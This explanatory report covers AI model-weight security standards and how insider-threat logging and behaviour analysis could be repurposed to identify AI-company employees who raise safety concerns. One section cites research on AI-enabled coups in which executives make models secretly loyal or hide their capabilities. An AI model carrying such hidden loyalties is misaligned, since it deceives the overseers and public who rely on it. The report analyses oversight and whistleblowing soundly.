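# AI model-weight security and the power to monitor staff

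## Model weights, security levels and the argument about repurposing

Model-weight security protects trained AI models against theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. Security researchers have urged the leading AI companies to guard their weights against foreign states with measures including logging what employees do, limiting their access and vetting new hires. Few people dispute the purpose, but the same measures give a company's leaders a detailed record of their own staff, including any who think the company is doing something dangerous. It is an open question whether leaders could use weight security to find and silence those people, and whether another design would stop thieves without giving leaders that power.

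### What a thief gets

A developer normally keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can watch for abuse, block some requests and cut off a customer. The developer can do none of this with a stolen copy. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on the highest level of protection, said in the talk *Security* that a thief can also remove the model's safety training.

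Stealing a model is also far cheaper than making one. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which the weights themselves may reveal. Both models are now old, but the gap between training and running costs is still the reason to steal the weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

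Exfiltration, the copying of protected data out of an organisation, can involve more than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model that works immediately, while stolen insights let a thief with enough chips, data and engineers build several generations of better models.

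For employees, the physical difference between weights and insights matters more. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few servers and watch for large transfers. An insight may fit into a few lines of code or a remark at a party, and researchers carry it home in their heads. A company can therefore protect weights largely by guarding machines, but to protect insights it has to restrict people, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect broader restrictions on daily work.

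### Five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 scale runs from security level 1 (SL1) to security level 5 (SL5). Each level answers to a class of attacker, numbered OC1 to OC5 for "operational capacity", and a system at a given level would probably defeat most attackers of the matching class. The definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted, measure an attack in people, time and money:

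- SL1 stops amateurs (OC1), roughly one person with some security knowledge who spends several days and up to $1,000.
- SL2 stops most professional opportunists (OC2), such as a capable hacker who gives the target several weeks and up to $10,000.
- SL3 stops crime syndicates and insiders (OC3), which means ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a single disgruntled employee who already has access.
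- SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state agencies (OC4), on the scale of 100 specialists who work for a year with up to $10 million and a state's legal and technical help.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5), in which about 1,000 people spend years and up to $1 billion.

SL3 is the first security level to cover employees. RAND grouped them with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although an employee has far less money and far more access. The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, which consists of the staff, tools and rules an organisation uses to detect and investigate harm by its own people.

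The levels are cumulative, so a company that aims for SL4 or SL5 because it fears a foreign state also takes on everything SL3 prescribes for employees. This makes sense because states recruit insiders. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few further ahead and some well behind. If that was right, many companies were only then reaching the level at which employees are considered part of the threat.

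The pressure has grown since then. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, reported that researchers concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. A month later Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, described AI companies recruiting from intelligence agencies.

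### Four people whom monitoring can confuse

The word "insider" has a narrow and a wide meaning. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, uses the narrow one, which is a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. It notes that the British government's authority on personnel security switched in 2023 to a wider definition, which covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access. A company has at most a handful of insiders in the narrow sense, while the wide sense includes everybody who works there, even the chief executive. The wide meaning is better suited to the question of executives' power because it leaves open whether the danger comes from executives or their staff.

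Among ordinary employees, four kinds of person can look alike to a monitoring system.

Weight security exists to stop spies, who pass secrets to a foreign state or a rival and try to stay hidden. To show how easily secrets can get out, Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who walked out of Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

A leaker gives confidential information to a journalist, whether for public-spirited or petty reasons. Doing so usually breaks a promise of confidentiality, and whistleblower laws tend to give much weaker protection for talking to a newspaper than for reporting to a regulator.

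A protected disclosure is an employee's report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. Statutes differ in which reports they cover. LawAI notes that California's whistleblower statute covers only reports of lawbreaking. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even where the company has broken no law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

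An internal objector argues in a meeting, writes a memo or declines a task, and sends nothing out of the building. The objection may even be that security is too weak. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), some OpenAI staff were raising concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. A system built to protect the weights could therefore pick out an employee who is warning that the weights are badly protected. The federal bill would protect some of these complaints, since it covers security holes through which a foreign state could steal weights.

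An employee who opens many safety-test results late one evening, copies some of them and then writes to someone outside the company could be a spy, a leaker or someone preparing a report to a regulator. The recipient, the purpose and the law in force distinguish these cases, but an access log contains little information about them.

Monitoring for discontent may also draw attention to the objector. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an American association, suggests that AI can flag changes of tone in employees' messages, shifts in what they access and dips in productivity. It proposes that angry employees might get "proactive engagement or HR intervention", but cautions against treating every disengaged employee as a threat. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a forum post, recommends watching employees for "dissatisfaction" and also recommends clear whistleblowing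 rules. Both pieces of advice may be sensible, but they mean that an employee with a grievance about safety can set off the same alert as one whom a foreign intelligence service might recruit.

The confusion also helps wrongdoers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* acknowledges that executives are right to worry about staff who release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

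OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around 1 October 2026. The two sides agree that contact with outsiders took place, but disagree about whether it was a leak or part of the job. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed the allegation that they had passed confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that the company cited a breach of its protocols. The researchers answered that they had not dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. One had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Another says he was told that the company had lost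 trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The commentary is advocacy by people who help whistleblowers, so it is not neutral.

### The argument in five steps

Repurposing means taking a control built to prevent theft and using it to find, deter or punish dissent. The argument for expecting this at AI companies has five steps. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument, but its parts come from security standards, insider-risk guidance, whistleblower advocacy and research on seizures of power.

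1. *High security levels require companies to monitor their staff.* RAND's benchmark calls for an insider-threat programme from SL3 upwards. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add software that learns each user's normal activity and flags departures from it. The step fails if a company can get the same protection by locking down its machines and leaving its people largely unwatched.

2. *The records that companies collect also reveal dissent.* Someone who can see which documents an employee reads, and whom that employee writes to, can often guess what the employee is worried about. If the system records only transfers out of the weight servers, there is little to guess from, and the step fails.

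3. *Executives control the records.* A security team ordinarily answers to the company's leaders, who can order a search or ask for the results of one. This would not hold at a company where an outside body kept the logs, or where each search needed the consent of someone the executives could not dismiss.

4. *The controls give executives more than ordinary corporate tools already do.* Employers can usually read company email and question colleagues without any weight-security programme, and they have money to work with. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk in 2024 because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Nobody needed a security log to apply that pressure. The step is about the added power alone, and it fails if the addition is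 small or if the same controls restrain executives at least as much as they help them.

5. *Detection lets executives silence people.* Once they know who the objector is, they can dismiss, sideline or sue, and a security breach makes a reason that outsiders struggle to check. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and they observe that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation. Employees who know that the records exist may also keep quiet before anyone runs a search. The step fails if the law or publicity makes punishment too costly, or if the employee has already told someone who can act.

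Each step can fail separately, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the next. A long list of staff controls in a security standard is evidence about whether staff are monitored, but not about who reads the results. A proven case of retaliation would show that executives can silence someone, but it would not show that weight security helped them do it unless the investigators had relied on weight-security controls. The argument doesn't require bad intentions at the start. A company could install every control out of sincere fear of espionage, and a later chief executive, or the same one in a crisis, could use them for something else.

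### Why a seizure of power needs secrecy

Retaliation against one employee is unjust and may hide an ordinary scandal. It would be worse if a company's leaders used advanced AI to take power that nobody has granted them. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers executives who conceal how capable their internal models are, or who have those models made secretly loyal to them. It also counts corporate whistleblowers among the historical checks on misconduct.

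Plans like these need secrecy, because a government that learned of a secret loyalty in time could refuse to deploy the model, and a board could remove the executive. Neither is likely to notice without help. The evidence is in training code, internal test results and the behaviour of unreleased models, and the people who see it are those who build and test the models. Transformer argues more generally that whistleblowers are vital to identifying potentially catastrophic risks, because many could emerge before release. A leader with such a plan would therefore have more reason to look for doubters among the staff than among journalists or regulators, who would probably first hear of it from an employee.

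Weak security carries a comparable danger. A hostile state that steals the weights can use the model however it likes, and employees who might have exposed a plot by their own executives cannot see what that state does with its copy.

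## What the security standards require of staff

The argument about repurposing begins with the claim that strong weight security requires a company to monitor its staff. RAND's 2024 report is the natural place to check this claim, because it lists concrete measures for each security level and later standards build on it. Most of the measures concern machines, such as encryption, software updates and locked server rooms. Fewer apply to people, and most of those first appear at the middle security levels.

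### RAND's staff controls, level by level

SL1 relies mostly on trust. The company expects employees to keep sensitive information on company devices but does not check that they do. Only relevant groups have access to the weights, and a log records which account opened them and when.

At SL2, the company expands its log to cover every "sensitive interaction", which RAND defined as direct access to the weights, to code that can reach them, or to any code or settings that affect the system's security. The log accepts new entries but allows no edits. The company also installs monitoring software on each device before it can join the internal network. One of RAND's examples is a root certificate, a file that can let the company decrypt web traffic leaving the device. The security team sends fake phishing emails to find employees who fall for them, and cameras cover the office. SL2 is meant to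 stop only outside hackers, but it may also let a company see much of what its staff do.

The insider-threat programme starts at SL3. The company runs background checks on every employee and, every six months, extensively screens anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Security staff review samples of the sensitive interactions by hand, and software checks for anomalies. The company tells employees that it monitors their interactions with the weights, which RAND said was meant to deter "nonaligned employees", a phrase that could cover a spy or an objector.

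Employees also learn to report suspicious behaviour by colleagues. RAND supported this with a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases somebody had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest. Because that figure covers only convicted employees, it does not measure how often people who steal nothing worry their colleagues. A company that wanted to act on such reports would need to know that too.

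The SL4 programme has two tiers. The first covers everyone with access to internal resources such as the network or the codebase, which at an AI developer must be nearly the whole staff. RAND said this tier should be at least equal to the National Insider Threat Policy, which the US government applies to the handling of classified data. The second tier covers people with direct access to the weights and is based on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND wrote that this would involve "some level of employee monitoring" and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies, but it did not specify what the company should record. RAND also included occasional integrity tests. It thought it unclear how well they predict misconduct, but noted that some forms deter it.

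Other SL4 measures limit what employees may know and discuss. Some monitoring systems are invisible to most staff. The company treats details of the weight-security system as sensitive, and employees may not discuss them outside secure locations. Under this rule, an employee who explained a weakness in the system to an outsider would commit a security breach.

At SL4, preventing leaks takes priority over the company's other goals. The security team can veto decisions about networks, products and the work environment, and RAND wanted it to have "unreasonable" power to resist pressure, including from leadership. On paper, SL4 therefore strengthens the security team against executives as well as staff.

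SL5 adds few rules for employees. Nobody, however senior, may work with the system alone. Any system that holds or can access the weights must have protection equivalent to the US rules for Top Secret information in restricted compartments, although RAND did not think the government needed to accredit it. The only new item RAND lists under personnel security is physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material. Most of the other additions isolate machines or harden hardware.

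The table lists the main controls on staff. RAND often didn't specify what data a control requires, so the last column gives the minimum each would need to work.

| Level | Control | Data about the employee |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access log for the weights | Account name and time of access |
| SL2 | Record of all sensitive interactions | Actions on the weights, related code and security settings |
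| SL2 | Monitoring software on devices | State of the device, possibly its web traffic |
| SL2 | Fake phishing emails | Who responded |
| SL3 | Background checks, with six-monthly screening for people with sensitive access | Personal history, regularly updated |
| SL3 | Human and automated review of sensitive interactions | Content of sampled exchanges, departures from normal patterns |
| SL3 | Reports by colleagues | Behaviour that someone found suspicious |
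| SL3 | Two approvals for changes to sensitive code | Who wrote and who approved each change |
| SL4 | Insider-threat programme for everyone with internal access | Activity on company systems |
| SL4 | Reliability programme for people with direct access to the weights | Continuing assessment of the person |
| SL4 | Occasional integrity tests | Test results |
| SL4 | Log of every entry to the protected area | Who came in and when |
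| SL5 | Supervised access for everyone | What a second person sees |

The list supports the claim that strong security, as RAND described it, includes monitoring staff. It is less clear that monitoring contributes much of the protection. RAND's summary of SL3 lists the measures it considered critical or foundational against insiders: fewer people with access, interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, and several independent layers of defence. The summary doesn't mention the insider-threat programme, although the benchmark includes it. A company that dropped the programme would fall short of SL3, but it might still be better protected than one that vetted everyone thoroughly and left the weights easy to copy.

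None of RAND's controls calls for a record of what employees believe, but its account of how spies recruit people gives a security team a reason to look at employees' opinions. A recruiter can hide whom he works for and present the theft as a way to serve a cause the target believes in. RAND's examples are an employee who thinks the company should be more transparent and one who thinks AI progress should be slower. Many people who object to an AI company's conduct on safety grounds hold one of these views. A security team that took RAND's warning seriously could easily start to keep a record of employees' beliefs.

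RAND included some ways for worried staff to report problems. From SL3, anyone can report a security risk to the leadership, and the company has to investigate it. At SL4, employees also receive instructions on whom to tell if they suspect illegitimate access. RAND suggested the FBI for cases involving a senior company official, so the benchmark does allow for the possibility that an executive is the thief. Both channels are for security problems, so they don't help an employee who believes that a well-guarded model is dangerous.

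### How RAND chose the measures

RAND drew mainly on interviews with about 30 experts (32 according to one chapter of its report, 31 according to another). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security. The others included government security specialists, security experts from industry and two insider-threat specialists.

The researchers listed ways to steal weights and estimated, with the experts, how feasible each was for each class of attacker. They then placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it was meant to stop, and revised the lists over several rounds of comments. The lists reflect informed judgement about what ought to work, and RAND did not measure how many thefts any staff control prevents.

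RAND's breakdown of its interviewees has no category for employment lawyers or staff representatives. Its published interview questions covered drawbacks such as harm to productivity, but not whether a company might misuse a measure against its own people. The benchmarks therefore shouldn't count as expert opinion on whether the staff controls are safe from such misuse.

The experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that companies should put significant effort into reducing it, but they agreed far less on how. They broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2, disagreed somewhat over details at SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

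RAND found that the most controversial measures at these two levels were those likely to substantially harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. RAND did not say how they divided over integrity tests or employee monitoring. But these measures plainly affect a company's culture, so a company that wanted to omit some could probably find a reputable security expert who agreed.

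### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, began to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed rules. They wrote the draft (version 0.1, March 2026) for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, for contributing, but this does not imply that those contributors endorse the draft. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

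That aim explains the draft's narrow scope. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chips, and leaves many others for later versions. It supplements the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and draws on ten families of controls from that catalogue. Because many measures are left for later versions, a measure's absence from the draft is only weak evidence that the finished standard will omit it. For example, the draft has no family for audit logs, perhaps because a company can set those up fairly quickly.

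The personnel-security family contains three controls. The first requires the company to assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the job's access to the protected models and to critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is for jobs with ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights.

The second control is screening. Employees at every level, including SenL-1, fill in a "Private SF-86", a private version of the long disclosure form that the US government uses for security clearances. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company also interviews the employee and the employee's references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. RAND proposed more frequent screening at SL3, every six months, but only for people with sensitive access.

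The third control concerns the agreements that employees sign:

- At SenL-1 and SenL-2, employees sign a standard non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them.
- At SenL-3 they also have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- At SenL-4 they give notice of travel and acknowledge that certain actions need a second person's approval.
- At SenL-5 they accept special rules for custodians and restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

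The draft leaves the full terms of the non-disclosure agreements to a separate document on the sensitivity levels. Its own text on them has no exception for protected disclosures. The omission may be harmless, since a contract cannot always override whistleblower law, but an employee reading a new agreement may not know that.

The draft's insider-threat programme increases monitoring with each sensitivity level, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits to close monitoring of what custodians do on restricted systems. The programme brings together information security, personnel security, human resources, the legal department and physical security. The company can suspend an employee's access when signs of risk appear.

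Thiergart and colleagues reprint NIST's explanation of insider-threat programmes, which covers much of what RAND left unspecified at SL4. Under the federal rules, agencies monitor what individual employees do on classified computers and give the insider-threat team access to information held by other offices. NIST considers personnel records especially important because "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime, and it suggests that these signs can guide more targeted monitoring. It also warns that using personnel records could raise significant privacy concerns, and it wants lawyers involved to keep the monitoring legal.

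Repurposing could begin in much this way without anybody breaking the rules. An employee argues repeatedly with managers about a model's safety, and the arguments go into a personnel file. The insider-threat team reads the file and decides to watch the employee more closely. Each step fits NIST's guidance, and the company's leaders need not have ordered any of them. The legal review that NIST recommends would catch unlawful monitoring, but an employer can often monitor its own systems lawfully, so the reviewers might find nothing to object to.

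The rules for entering buildings might change working life more than the screening does. Under the draft, an SL5 company develops, trains and internally runs its models on a network with no outside connection, with every access point inside a shielded area called a Red Zone. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, even an executive or someone at SenL-4, must be escorted continuously by someone at SenL-5, and the company logs everything they do there.

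If most research takes place on that network, the company can either put a large share of its researchers through the most demanding vetting or have them work beside someone who has passed it. Either way, a researcher would seldom be alone with a colleague where they see the evidence about a model. They could still talk elsewhere, but they could not view the test results on a screen there.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge limits to their personnel controls. They describe the five levels as the best feasible private approximation of government clearances, and they doubt that private vetting is enough against a leading intelligence agency. They also list as unresolved whether companies can carry out the monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, such as California, where many AI companies are based, and Illinois. A company may therefore need classified contracts, shared intelligence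 or new legislation to vet and monitor staff adequately. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, likewise proposed a national programme with personnel security as one of its five areas of work. Government involvement might let somebody other than the company's executives help decide who is trustworthy. It could also give the executives better information about their employees than any private employer can obtain.

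### Why protecting ideas reaches into conversations

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 for their July 2026 report on algorithmic insights. Half of the 20 experts took part remotely in their own time. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well each security level would protect against attacks. The researchers compared the two sets of answers to find levels that were too weak or too strong, and adjusted the measures.

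They identified 44 ways to steal an insight. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to insights, and several of those involve ordinary human contact: a stranger draws an employee out in conversation, someone reads a researcher's screen over their shoulder, or a former employee takes knowledge to a new job. The experts ranked human intelligence (using people to obtain secrets) as the most serious category of threat. They worried particularly about staff accidentally revealing something at a conference or social event. They thought even an amateur could use some of these methods, including getting knowledge from former employees.

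Because model weights are so large, a company can watch for transfers of them without reading anything its employees write. But a training technique may fit into a short, ordinary-looking message, so a person or a program has to read the message to find out whether it contains the technique.

The same idea also exists in several forms at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists as code, in internal documentation and in its developers' heads. If the company secures only the code, a thief can still take the documentation or talk to a developer. The researchers also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't just protect its few most valuable insights. It has to cover documents, chat, screens and conversations more or less in general.

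This affects dissent. A program that scans messages for training techniques will also scan a memo accusing the chief executive of hiding test results, even though the memo is not an algorithmic insight and the test results usually aren't either. An employee who objects to how a model was trained can hardly explain the objection without describing the training, which may well be a protected insight.

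The five security levels become progressively more intrusive. The lowest two are mostly good ordinary practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, compartments and controls against insiders. Levels 4 and 5 could involve vetting to government standards, isolated facilities and, according to the researchers' summary, restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Limits on travel and communication would make it harder for a foreign agent to meet a researcher, but also harder for a researcher to exchange information with an outside safety group.

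A company can protect its weights without adopting all of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the two scales as separate choices, and suggest that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. They take no position on which insights deserve protection. Fear of weight theft is therefore a poor justification for reading employees' messages, and a company that wants to read them should have to argue that its ideas need guarding as well. The two overlap somewhat, because RAND's SL4 programme for weights already covers everyone with access to the network or the codebase. But the security case for broad monitoring of people is considerably stronger for ideas than for weights.

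### What binds companies today

None of these documents is binding. RAND described its 2024 benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and its researchers call the insight levels descriptive. The SL5 draft is an early version that companies may adopt or ignore. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on security, but neither makes RAND's scale legally binding.

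NIST notes that organisations that handle classified information must run insider-threat programmes under a presidential order and the National Insider Threat Policy. An AI company that took on classified work would probably have to run one for the people and systems involved, whether or not it followed RAND's levels. It might then find it convenient to extend the programme to the rest of its staff.

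Apart from that, the companies mostly set their own rules. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, an essay on a personal website, Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy includes safety roadmaps, regular risk reports, executive approval and external review. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, which links categories of severe harm to a review of safeguards, and a newer Frontier Governance Framework. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework starts with early-warning tests, then moves to mitigation and a decision on whether to accept the remaining risk. As the essay describes them, these are procedures for judging and reporting risk, and employees can't learn from them what their company records about its staff.

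RAND observed in 2024 that company policies of this type often define a security level by the attackers it should stop, but that they had not yet set out concrete plans for stopping them. The company can therefore choose how to meet the level. It could make the weights very hard to copy, watch its employees closely, or combine the two, and outsiders would have trouble telling which it had chosen.

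Observers agree that no company has reached the top of the scale. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have the measures for protecting insights at the lowest two levels and could probably start on the third now. These are impressions, and nobody has published an audit showing which staff controls a given company operates.

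The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, judged that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the present path, companies will probably reach the thresholds for automated AI research before they reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues list companies close to those thresholds among the main intended users of their standard. If the leaders of such a company decided to move to SL5, its researchers could go from ordinary background checks to escorted work in shielded rooms within the six months the task force is planning for, just as AI systems were taking over much of their work.

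## Logging and behaviour analysis

The second step of the argument is that the records a company collects to guard against theft also reveal dissent. Logs are the best test of this claim because most of the other controls either write to them or depend on them.

### From a laptop to an analyst's screen

When an employee uses a work laptop to open an internal memo about a model's safety tests, the document system records this, and monitoring software on the laptop may record it separately. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, guidance that several governments issued jointly in August 2024, covers what a good record contains. According to Alston Privacy, a legal blog, the guidance's baseline list includes the type of event, a device identifier, the network addresses at both ends of the connection and an accurate timestamp. An investigator would also want the account name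 and the file name, but the record doesn't need to include any of the memo's text.

The record then goes to the central log system, or SIEM, which gathers security records from across the company. *Priority logs for SIEM/SOAR ingestion*, Australian government guidance on which records to collect first, covers endpoint-monitoring software, Windows and Linux machines, cloud services and network devices. SecurityWeek reported that the agencies behind the 2024 guidance also want one reliable time source for all systems. A shared clock lets an analyst put events from a laptop, a mail server and a building's network in order.

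Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects outgoing files and messages for sensitive content. If the employee attaches the memo to an email, it may raise an alert naming the sender, the recipient and the file. Behaviour analysis (UEBA) software compares the employee's activity with what is normal for that person. Accessing one memo would not change the employee's risk score, but accessing 30 documents from other departments late in the evening would raise it.

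*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulated 51 days at a company, whose staff produced 2,904 records of logins, Slack messages, work tickets, emails and file copies. One AI model read the records a week at a time and escalated anyone who showed two suspicious signals. A second stage received that person's full timeline and Slack history, and returned a verdict of innocent, suspicious or likely threat, with the evidence and a recommended action. An analyst would therefore see a named colleague and a written case against them, whereas an older system might have shown only a line of network data.

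Retention periods vary. The 2024 guidance warns that a company can take up to 18 months to discover an incident and, as Alston Privacy notes, that default retention periods are often too short. Uber keeps one set of security records, described below, for 13 months. A company that keeps records this long can look back over a year or more of an employee's work, including months when nobody suspected them of anything.

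### Two searches of the same records

An analyst can search for a weight thief or a dissenter with the same software and the same data, namely the account, file, time and destination. To find a thief, the analyst could list every account that read the weight files last month, then keep those that later sent a lot of data to an outside address. A search for a dissenter could start with the accounts that opened a memo before a newspaper described it, and keep those that wrote to anyone outside the company.

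The search for the dissenter may even be easier. In a hypothetical case, 40 people open the memo and three of them email an outside address that week. The analyst can narrow the search to those three. All of them then face an investigation, even though the source may be someone else who used a private phone.

OpenAI reportedly uses ChatGPT to trace leaks to the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays an account from The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, Slack messages and email. It identifies files or channels that contain the published facts and shows who had access to them. Palazzolo's original story, *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*,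 described the method as cross-referencing articles with access logs. It isn't clear whether the company has caught anyone this way. The reports are good evidence that such a search is practical, but only weak evidence that weight security made it possible, because they didn't say that the tool grew out of weight security.

A central log system lets an investigator combine records from different systems. Without one, an investigator who wanted to know which of the people who opened a memo had also written to an outsider might have to ask two departments for their data and match it by hand. There are also sound security reasons to combine records. In simulated attacks, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that software which linked signals across systems caught 98 per cent of the attacks that touched two or more of them. A company that kept its records separate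 to protect dissenters would probably miss some thieves.

Keeping logs for a long time, however, helps more with finding leakers than with preventing theft of the weights. If an analyst discovers in March that somebody copied the weights in January, the logs may lead to an arrest and show which security gap to close, but they can't bring the weights back. The same delay matters much less to an executive who wants to punish a leaker or frighten the next one.

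### Records that reveal little except theft

The same objection doesn't apply to every record. Some are nearly useless for finding dissenters, as the table shows.

| Record | Use against theft | What it reveals about a worried employee |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of data leaving the weight servers | Reveals a large transfer | Almost nothing |
| Reads of the weight files | Identifies who could have copied them | Little beyond the person's job |
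| Changes to the weight servers' code and settings | Reveals preparation for a theft | Little |
| Openings of a decoy weight file | Reveals somebody looking for weights | Almost nothing |
| Login times and devices | Reveals a stolen account | Little alone, but can support a suspicion |
| Openings of documents and test results | Reveals someone collecting technical secrets | Which subjects worry them |
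| Recipients and times of emails and messages | Reveals contact with a rival or foreign agent | Contact with a regulator, lawyer or reporter |
| Text of emails and messages | Reveals a technique leaving the company | Their opinions, in their own words |
| Prompts to AI agents | Reveals planning, or an agent that misbehaved | Their questions and plans |

The first four records concern a small number of machines and make up much of the logging that RAND prescribed at SL1 and SL2. The second step of the argument mostly fails for these records, because an executive who searched them for critics would find only engineers doing their normal work.

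The last four concern what people read, write and ask. They matter most for protecting algorithmic insights and for spotting spies before they get near the weights. The second step holds here because software that searches messages for insights also has to read personal and political ones.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A company could sincerely tell a worried employee that its software searches only for thieves and gives them nothing to fear, and still be wrong. The simple arithmetic below shows how, using invented numbers.

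Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, one of whom is stealing for a foreign state. Another 20 are worried about safety and in touch with outsiders, such as a regulator, a lawyer or an independent research group. The company's detector has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the thief, a 30 per cent chance of flagging each worried employee and a 1 per cent chance of flagging each of the others.

| Group | People | Chance of a flag | Expected flags | Share of all flags |
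|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.6% |
| Worried employees in touch with outsiders | 20 | 30% | 6 | 10.6% |
| Everyone else | 4,979 | 1% | about 50 | 87.8% |

The detector flags nearly seven worried employees for each thief. Most of the 57 or so flags are for people who are neither, but an analyst can clear them only by looking at what each one did. Even a security team looking only for a spy would learn the names of about six colleagues who talk to outsiders about safety.

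This result depends mainly on the 30 per cent flag rate for worried employees. If the detector flagged them at the same 1 per cent rate as everybody else, it would flag 0.2 of them on average, far fewer than one per thief. At 4.5 per cent, it would flag an average of 0.9, the same as for the thief. A detector that always caught the thief would still flag six worried employees, as it would in a year with no thief. The 1 per cent rate for other staff affects only how much other work the analysts have. Doubling the number of worried employees to 40 would double the number of them flagged.

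The true figure may be above 1 per cent, because a detector looks for contact with outsiders, reading of material from outside one's own team and changes in routine, and somebody preparing a complaint may well do all three. But an employee who makes one phone call to a regulator from home may look ordinary.

Security teams often deal with false alarms by waiting for a second or third warning about the same person. In this example, waiting protects ordinary employees far better than worried ones. Suppose the company runs the detector every month for a year, the thief is active throughout, and the monthly results are independent. If analysts look only at people flagged at least twice, their list has about 50 names: the thief, 18 of the 20 worried employees and around 31 others. Worried employees' share of the list rises from roughly a tenth to more than a third. Real results would not be independent,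 but any habit that repeatedly sets off the detector would have the same effect.

*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) studied this kind of accumulation mathematically, for decoys that a company plants to catch insiders. In its model, the best amount of evidence to require depends on how harmful it is to miss a thief compared with falsely accusing an honest employee. It also found that requiring more evidence may not spare honest employees in practice, because a company that wants to catch as many thieves as before will add decoys or watch for longer. The company's leaders normally decide how much a false accusation matters, although the employee bears most of the harm.

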